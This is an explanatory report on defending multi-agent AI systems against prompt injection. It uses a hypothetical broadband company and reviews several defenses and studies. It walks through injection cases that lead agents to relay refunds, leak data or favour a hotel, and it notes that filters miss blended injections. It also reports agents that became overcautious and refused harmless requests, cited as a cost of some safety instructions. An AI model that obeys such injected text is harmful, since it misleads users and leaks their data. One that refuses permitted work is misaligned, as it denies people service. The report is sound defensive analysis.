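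This is a sensible way to test the validator, because a model's refusal can't hide a gap in the rules. But Fokou found gaps during testing, added rules to close them and reported the results of the improved version. The score therefore shows that the rules can cover these attacks, but it is weaker evidence about attacks Fokou had not seen. Fifty legitimate actions are also too few to establish a false alarm rate near zero. A validator that wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate actions would still have an 8% chance of blocking none of the fifty.

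Fokou also says that the system is safe with only the fixed rules, pattern matcher and classifier. But in the published breakdown, the language model stopped 73 of the 280 attacks. The model has a default limit of 100 calls a day, which an attacker could try to use up before the main attack.

In preliminary runs with live agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack, with or without the validator. Fokou takes this as evidence that current models are well trained to refuse. The attacks may also have been easy to recognize, since Malla and Siby's fake repair got Sonnet 4.6 to leak session data. Either way, the runs could not show whether the validator stops a relay between real agents.

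The validator has known gaps as well. It checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, so a hijacked agent could write a harmful script and then run it. The whole design depends on the engine, so an attacker who compromised it would control everything.

### What the industry recommends

In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends limiting tools and actions through controls outside the model's reasoning. It favors supplementing these limits with classifiers, because strict limits can make an agent less useful. The Forum also says the right controls differ between kinds of agents, so it does not recommend a uniform minimum.

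NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* expresses more doubt about using models as guards. In six months of testing agents, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, often found the same four problems: anyone inside the company could use the agent, the agent could run arbitrary code, nothing limited its outgoing connections, and passwords or tokens were readable in plain text. Some developers had a second model review commands, but these reviewers tend to approve routine programming work, such as installing a package. Installing a package that an attacker controls is enough to run the attacker's code.

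The team's experience also shows why a company needs several layers of protection. Where network limits were in place, the testers could not connect directly to the agent's computer and had to work through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They could still get credentials out through the chat window, which keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so its post is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens.

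NVIDIA advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the user who calls it, but a multi-agent system needs a stricter rule. ServiceNow matched permissions this way by default, which gave the ticket-reading agents in Costello's test an administrator's access. The user's permissions should be the upper limit, and each agent should have its own, narrower list.

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, released a list of the ten main risks for AI agents on December 9, with contributions from more than 100 people. The list includes cascading failures, in which one bad output triggers harm across several agents, and insecure communication between agents. In its launch post, OWASP calls the listed risks real rather than theoretical. It cites incidents of memory poisoning and rogue agents, but none of cascading failures or insecure communication between agents.

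*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), by the list's co-lead, gives an example involving secret storage. A coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks during a handoff to an orchestrating agent with lower privilege. An attacker then asks that agent to make a private repository public. Tokens tied to one workflow would limit the damage. Sotiropoulos also advises monitoring every agent and not trusting instructions from other agents. Of the three sets of advice, this is the closest to a uniform minimum.

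The Forum discusses a simple rule that no agent should have all three parts of what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This works well for a single agent, but a team can have all three even if none of its members does. The broadband company's ticket sorter reads strangers' text, its records agent can see private data and its chat agent writes to customers. The company would have to apply the rule to every group of connected agents, and few useful customer service systems would pass.

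### A guardrail at the entrance

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) shows what can happen when most of a system's protection is where user messages enter. Milliman, a consulting firm, built a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall, in southwest England. A guardrail checked whether each user's message was about travel, and a supervisor then divided the request among several tools. After the guardrail, the model had written instructions to follow, but there were no independent checks.

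DeepKeep, an AI security company, attacked the assistant through its public address and reported nine problems. Some were minor, such as an invented story about tourists. In the more serious cases, the assistant inserted false records, disclosed a supposed customer's booking details and changed the structure of the hotel database. A better guardrail might have caught the request to change the database, but a permission check would be more reliable, because a booking assistant doesn't need to change a database's structure.

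In another test, a hotel owner added a fake official notice to the hotel's database entry saying that its competitors had lost their licenses. When a user later asked for a room, the assistant reported that this was the only hotel available. Checking the user's message could not have prevented this, because the message was harmless.

Milliman recommends checks on inputs, tool calls and outputs, and continuous monitoring. But it tested DeepKeep's firewall, a product DeepKeep sells, only on users' messages. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, though Milliman doesn't give the number of attempts. These figures don't show how well all the recommended protections would work together.

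### Identical filters miss the same attacks

Agents with the same filter share its gaps, and Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, measured how large such a gap can be. The study compared obvious injections with ones written to blend in with the surrounding document, on 45 tasks involving finance, law and general questions. The filters were language models that had seen a few examples of obvious attacks, and a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3:

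| Filter | Obvious injections detected | Blended injections detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.1% | 0% |

Adding Llama Guard 3 as a second filter would not have caught any more blended injections. The test is unfair in one respect, because its makers trained it to recognize harmful content such as violence, and bad financial advice doesn't look violent. But a company using it as a general safety layer might not realize that. The language model filters were also nearly always confident when they were wrong, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would not have helped much.

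An injection that gets past the filter does harm only if the agent follows it. The agent on Llama followed 11.8% of blended injections and 18.9% of obvious ones, while the agent on Gemini followed 65.9% of blended injections and 55.4% of obvious ones. If detection and obedience are independent, blending raises the share of injections that both get past the filter and mislead the agent from about 1% to 11% for Llama, and from zero to 29% for Gemini. The models are small or old, so these rates are not a guide to current products.

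Adding three examples of blended text to the filter's instructions raised Gemini's detection rate from 54.8% to 90.4%, but Llama's only from 11.1% to 19.4%. An attacker could also adapt to the improved filter, as Nasr and colleagues did with other defenses. Adding more agents that run on the same model is not a dependable check either. When Pai had three agents debate their answers, attacks succeeded more often on Llama and less often on Gemini.

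These results are a good reason not to rely on one filter everywhere, but the company can still set a uniform minimum by requiring a check at every point and using different methods. Fokou combines rules, a classifier, a language model and a person for this reason. Layers that don't interpret text are also unaffected by how an attack is worded.

### Delays and false alarms

Every check takes time. In Fokou's tests, the fixed rules took less than a thousandth of a second, while the classifier typically took 1.9 seconds and the language model 2.1. Most of the classifier's delay came from technical overhead that Fokou expects to remove. A task with 20 actions that each need the language model would take about 40 seconds longer. That delay wouldn't matter in an overnight job, but it might bother a customer waiting for a reply in a chat window.

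Checking at more points also causes more false alarms. If DeepKeep's 4% rate applied independently at five points instead of one, the system would interrupt 18.5% of legitimate tasks. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that some filters of that period raised false alarms over words common in injections. Two advanced filters, one of them from Meta, flagged a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore". A customer who asked the broadband company to ignore an earlier complaint could have set off such a filter.

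In Fokou's maximum-security setting, 14 of the 18 false alarms came from the classifier, which its developer had trained on injection texts rather than agents' actions. Fokou warns that people will switch the protection off if it raises too many false alarms. Asking a person to decide has a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing every output is impractical when several agents work at once, and that users may approve requests without reading them.

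The company can best answer this objection by applying quick checks to every agent and tool, and keeping slower checks for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Permission checks, network limits and secret storage add little delay, and Fokou's fixed rules and pattern matcher blocked none of the legitimate actions. Permission lists still take work to maintain, and if a list leaves out something an agent needs, it will block that legitimate work every time.

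### When agents become too suspicious

Protection can also make agents less willing to work together. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. They sent one agent a hostile message that could spread from agent to agent, and recorded whether the team eventually caused an explosion.

The researchers tried four defenses and gave each to all seven agents. Two were safety instructions. One told the agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to try to stop such messages from spreading. The other two defenses were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a hostile message safely. In one memory, the agent refused, and in the other it also warned the other agents.

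In a separate test, the researchers measured cooperation by how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. The table shows averages for five OpenAI models from 2024:

| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to be wary and act | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
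| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the team safer but much less cooperative. When told to be wary and act, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o accepted 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. The memories didn't reduce cooperation on average, and the one that included a warning to others also prevented the most explosions. So the "tax" in the title depends on the defense, and protecting every agent doesn't have to make the team less cooperative.

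Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation and that they used simple attacks. They also never protected only some of the agents, so their results cannot show whether protecting all seven was better or worse than protecting the most important ones. All four defenses were meant to change how the models reason. A permission check on the laboratory robot would not have made any agent more suspicious, although it could have blocked some legitimate experiments.

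### Agents the company doesn't control

A company cannot install its own checks inside a contractor's agent, and it may not know which model the agent runs on. The Frontier Model Forum treats security as a responsibility that developers, operators, tool providers and users share. Sharing responsibility is reasonable, but it lets an attacker look for whichever of them has done the least.

The company can still apply its minimum protections where outside agents and tools connect to its system. OpenParallax does this for tools connected through MCP. Each request to an outside tool server goes through the validator first, which requires no support from the agent or the server. The broadband company could similarly treat everything from the contractor's scheduling agent as untrusted text and allow that agent to request only appointments.

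For outside tools, the Forum describes directories of vetted products and recommends testing anything else in a sandbox before giving it real data. A provider can change a tool after it passes the test, so Sotiropoulos advises companies to lock the version they use and check a digital signature that shows who supplied it. This works for software that a company runs itself, but not for an agent running on a contractor's computers, because the contractor can change the agent at any time.

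Border checks also can't protect information after it has left. The scheduling agent needs a customer's address to send an engineer, and once it has the address, the customer depends on the contractor's security.

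## Controlling what one agent may ask of another

Giving every agent at the broadband company the same checks would not necessarily stop the relayed refund. The ticket sorter is allowed to recommend a next step, the orchestrator is allowed to give work to the records agent, and the records agent is allowed to pay refunds, so together they can send money to a stranger without any of them breaking a rule.

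Yang and colleagues examine this pattern in a test case called CFH-Hard, in which trusted agents relay outside text to an agent that can run code or send email. To see the violation clearly, one has to track the request's origin and authority across the whole run.

Permissions can have the same gap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an access token that permits reading documents and sending email. Nothing in the token prevents an agent from reading a confidential document and then emailing it to an outsider.

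### Asking a model whether a handoff fits the goal

A company could have a model read each handoff and judge whether calling the other agent is related to the user's objective and likely to further it. LlamaFirewall, a published set of defenses, includes such a check.

*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past these checks, even when advanced models did the checking. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Three of its four authors also wrote the 2025 study in which web pages got code agents to run malicious programs.

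They blame brittle definitions of what fits the goal and the checking model's partial view of what is going on. They also argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in these systems. A checker that rejected every unforeseen step would remove the flexibility that makes an orchestrator useful. At the broadband company, a checker that saw only the handoff could not know whether the customer was owed a refund.

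### ControlValve: fixing the permitted routes in advance

The paper's own defense, ControlValve, borrows from control-flow integrity, an older idea in software security. A program with this property can follow only the paths that a policy permits, so an intruder can't divert it to others. ControlValve applies the idea to calls between agents:

1. It generates a graph of the permitted calls, showing which agent may call which and in what order. This has to happen before any agent reads untrusted content, or hostile text could influence the graph.
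2. It generates a rule for each permitted call, describing when that call is acceptable. A model writes these rules without worked examples from the system in question.
3. While the agents work, ControlValve compares every call with the graph and blocks any call that is not on it.
4. A call on the graph must also satisfy its own rule.

For a request to summarize a web page, the graph might let the orchestrator call the web agent and then answer the user. The graph would not include the code agent, so even a convincing fake error message could not trigger a call to it.

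The graph gives less protection when the user's task needs both agents. If a user asks the system to find installation instructions online and follow them, the route from the web agent to the code agent has to be open, and security then depends on the rule for that call. Ordinary code can enforce a rule about a fixed fact, such as an account number, but deciding whether a request is reasonable takes judgment, and a model making that decision could also be misled. An automatically written rule may also be too loose or too strict for a particular company.

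A fixed graph also makes the system less able to recover from errors. If a page really can't be read without running a program, the system has to stop or ask the user.

### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) protects an agent by splitting its work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can only return values, such as a date or an address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces this split to a pattern Simon Willison proposed.

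Suppose a customer asks the broadband company to change their address to the one in a tenancy agreement. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a short program that gets the address from the document and enters it in the customer's account. The quarantined model then reads the document and returns the address. If the document also contains an instruction to cancel the contract, the contract isn't cancelled, because the program has no cancellation step.

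The split doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data itself. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The company could use such a policy to stop the agent from sending information from one customer's file to another customer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which, if it permits email, can't distinguish a normal message from one that carries stolen data.

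*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that untrusted data can still select among branches already in the plan but cannot add new ones. For example, if the plan is to change the address when the document is a tenancy agreement and otherwise ask the customer, the document determines which happens.

That guarantee applies to a single agent. It depends on the privileged model receiving only trusted instructions, and a handoff can break this condition. If the orchestrator and the records agent each run their own copy of CaMeL, and the records agent treats the orchestrator's message as its user's instruction, any hostile text in that message helps determine the records agent's plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* therefore sets a standard for the whole system: every tool call must stay within a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. To meet this standard, the broadband company would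 have to plan the task across all its agents, or at least preserve the labels on data that passes between them.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls against a policy without changing the agent's design. The policy lists which tools the agent may use and which argument values each may take, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

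In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the policy has to expand. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the policy narrows to permit Slack messages only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule permits sending email, so the call fails and the agent carries on with the summary.

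A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes along the way. It may read hostile text while doing so, so a separate program that solves logical formulas compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P permits, the program accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy permits nothing that the old one prohibited. Any other change needs approval. An attacker who misleads the model therefore cannot quietly give the agent more power, but might still get a careless user to approve the change.

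The researchers tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with injections planted in tool outputs. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 79.4% to 76.3%, while the share completed under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks there used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

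These tests automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore don't show how much the approval step adds. Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which cut the attack success rate to 2.5% by itself. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer would not need to approve every step.

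Shi and colleagues also tested a team built in AutoGen, with a coordinator and six specialists for jobs such as banking, email and web browsing. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. This is good evidence that a check on tool calls still works when several agents share a task. But the researchers applied one policy to the whole team, because all the agents worked for the same user. Progent can also give each agent its own policy, which would suit the broadband company better, but the researchers didn't try this in the team test. The attacks came from AgentDojo, which wasn't designed around handoffs.

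Like Fokou's validator, Progent checks only actions, so the ticket sorter's false recommendation would get past it. A rule would have to stop the refund itself. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

### Security and completed tasks

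*SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL and Progent with its own defense on the same AgentDojo tasks:

| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 56.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL was the most secure but completed only half as many legitimate tasks as the other two. This comparison comes from a competitor that had to adapt the published versions of CaMeL and Progent, and Progent did worse here than in its developers' tests. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another competitor, similarly found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of tasks. CaMeL also took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as Progent. The agreement between the two comparisons makes it more credible that CaMeL completes far fewer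 tasks, but both teams used AgentDojo tasks and had an interest in finding weaknesses in CaMeL.

A simple rule can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of approved payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two 2026 models. The attack failed against both models even without a defense. The list blocked seven tool calls that the attacker had prompted, but it also cut completion of legitimate tasks from 100% to 80% because it rejected a first payment to a new payee. The test used only 20 attack cases and one standard attack, so the list might have been more useful against a more persistent attacker.

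### Why agents need their own identities

A rule about who may request a refund works only if the refund tool can identify the requester. Many systems pass the user's access token from agent to agent. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes a token that covers both a company's projects and its personnel records. Such a token can't be changed after it is signed, so an orchestrator has to pass on all of it, which also gives the agents that work on projects access to the personnel records. ServiceNow's agents used an administrator's access in a similar way, and Google's triage agent posted from an account that other workflows trusted.

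If each agent has its own identity, a token can identify both the user and the agent. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a design in which one field identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and each handoff adds a level to the token. The refund tool could then accept a request from the records agent and reject one from the ticket sorter, even if both were working for the same customer. The company could also cut off one compromised agent without locking out the customer or the other agents.

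*Bounded Agents* points out that a list of everyone who handled a request doesn't limit what they can do. The permissions also have to shrink at each handoff. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two existing kinds of token, macaroons and Biscuit, that do this. Anyone who holds one can add restrictions before passing it on, but nobody can remove them.

These methods don't yet work everywhere. In Google's A2A protocol, agents declare their own identities, and *AIP* (2026) notes that nothing verifies an agent's authority to delegate a task. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace a request back to the person who made it.

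### Records that travel with a task

A delegation record is a signed note that accompanies a task and lists the original requester, the purpose and the permitted actions. In *Agentic JWT*, Goswami (2025) proposes an extended access token that ties each action to a user's intent in a form a service can verify. Linked records show which agent may carry out the next part of the task.

In this design, an agent's identity is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its prompt, tools and configuration. If someone secretly gave the ticket sorter a new tool, its fingerprint would change. But a hostile complaint would presumably leave it unchanged, since the agent reads the complaint only while running, so a hijacked agent would still have a valid identity. The company would also have to register a new fingerprint after every routine update. Goswami's *Secure Intent Protocol* (2026), a version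 of the design written for the body that develops internet standards, is still a draft.

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, gives a fuller design for US government agencies. Each record contains the sending and receiving agents, the permitted actions, the purpose in plain words, the policies that apply, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the previous record. The chain begins with a person. A central service signs each new record, but only if

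σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ

where σᵢ is the set of actions permitted at step i. An agent can therefore pass on some or all of its permissions but can't add any.

In Patil's example, a citizen applies for disability benefits. The intake agent may read records and check eligibility, but it gives a second agent permission only to read records. When the second agent tries to send data to an outside address, the service blocks the call because it isn't on the agent's list of permitted calls. The agent then makes a permitted call but produces a demographic profile of the citizen. A separate check blocks the profile because it isn't a type of output the task permits.

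SentinelAgent blocked all 150 attacks in Patil's test and none of the 366 legitimate actions. But Patil also wrote the test, and its attack categories match the rules that the system enforces, so the score mainly confirms that the software applies its rules correctly.

The check on purpose was much less reliable. A small language classifier compares the description of each subtask with the user's original goal. Without special training, it detected 1.7% of malicious descriptions. Training on 190 government examples raised this to 88.3%, but carefully reworded attacks cut detection to 13%. Some descriptions, such as "Coordinate benefits information with partner agencies," are ambiguous even to a person, because they could describe normal processing or an unauthorized disclosure. Without the purpose check, the lists of permitted calls and outputs still blocked all 150 attacks, so the stated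 purpose is probably more useful for investigating attacks than for blocking them.

Signatures also have limits. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares verifying only the last sender's signature, which can detect tampering by that sender, with verifying the whole chain, which takes more work but reveals tampering at any step. Neither method helps if a hijacked agent signs a harmful request itself. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tests a similar case, in which a compromised agent may hold the signing key and can forge an approval. The agent that carries out the action therefore also checks the action against a handwritten list of permissions, whatever the approval contains.

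### The broadband company with these controls

Suppose the company attaches a delegation record to every task, fixes the permitted routes between its agents, and adds rules to the refund tool. When the attacker's complaint arrives, the system creates a record that lists the sender as unverified, the purpose as sorting a complaint, and the permitted actions as setting a category and urgency and recommending a next step.

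The hostile text still makes the ticket sorter report an approved refund, and the orchestrator may accept the report. But when the orchestrator tries to give the refund to the records agent, the call fails because complaints have no route to that agent. If someone had left the route open by mistake, the refund tool would still reject the request, because the record doesn't permit refunds. But the false recommendation remains in the ticket and could deceive an employee who reads it.

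An instruction hidden in a customer's file is harder to stop. If the customer calls about a slow connection, the record permits only fault checks and an engineer's visit, so an attempted refund fails. If the customer calls about a refund, the record has to permit one, so the refund tool needs its own limits, such as paying only into the bank account on file and no more than the customer has paid. An instruction to send the money elsewhere would then fail, but one that increased the refund within the limit would succeed.

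Each control also makes some legitimate work harder:

| Attack | Request that fails | Legitimate task that becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint claims that a refund has approval | The orchestrator asks the records agent to pay it | A customer who asks for an overdue refund by email has to sign in or wait for an employee |
| A note in a customer's file asks for payment to a new bank account | The records agent calls the refund tool with that account | A customer who has changed banks has to prove that the new account is theirs |
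| An uploaded bill asks for another customer's papers | The document reader tries to open the other file | A woman who manages her mother's account has to register as her representative |

The address change from the tenancy agreement still works. The customer signs in and asks for it, so the record permits only a new address on that account. If the new home needs a different contract, the agents have to ask the customer for permission.

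Employees will see these delays every day but will rarely, if ever, see an attack, so they may ask for exceptions. Letting a signed-in customer request a refund through the complaints form adds little risk, because the record then identifies a verified customer. But adding refunds to the permitted actions for every complaint and opening a route to the records agent would make the original attack possible again.
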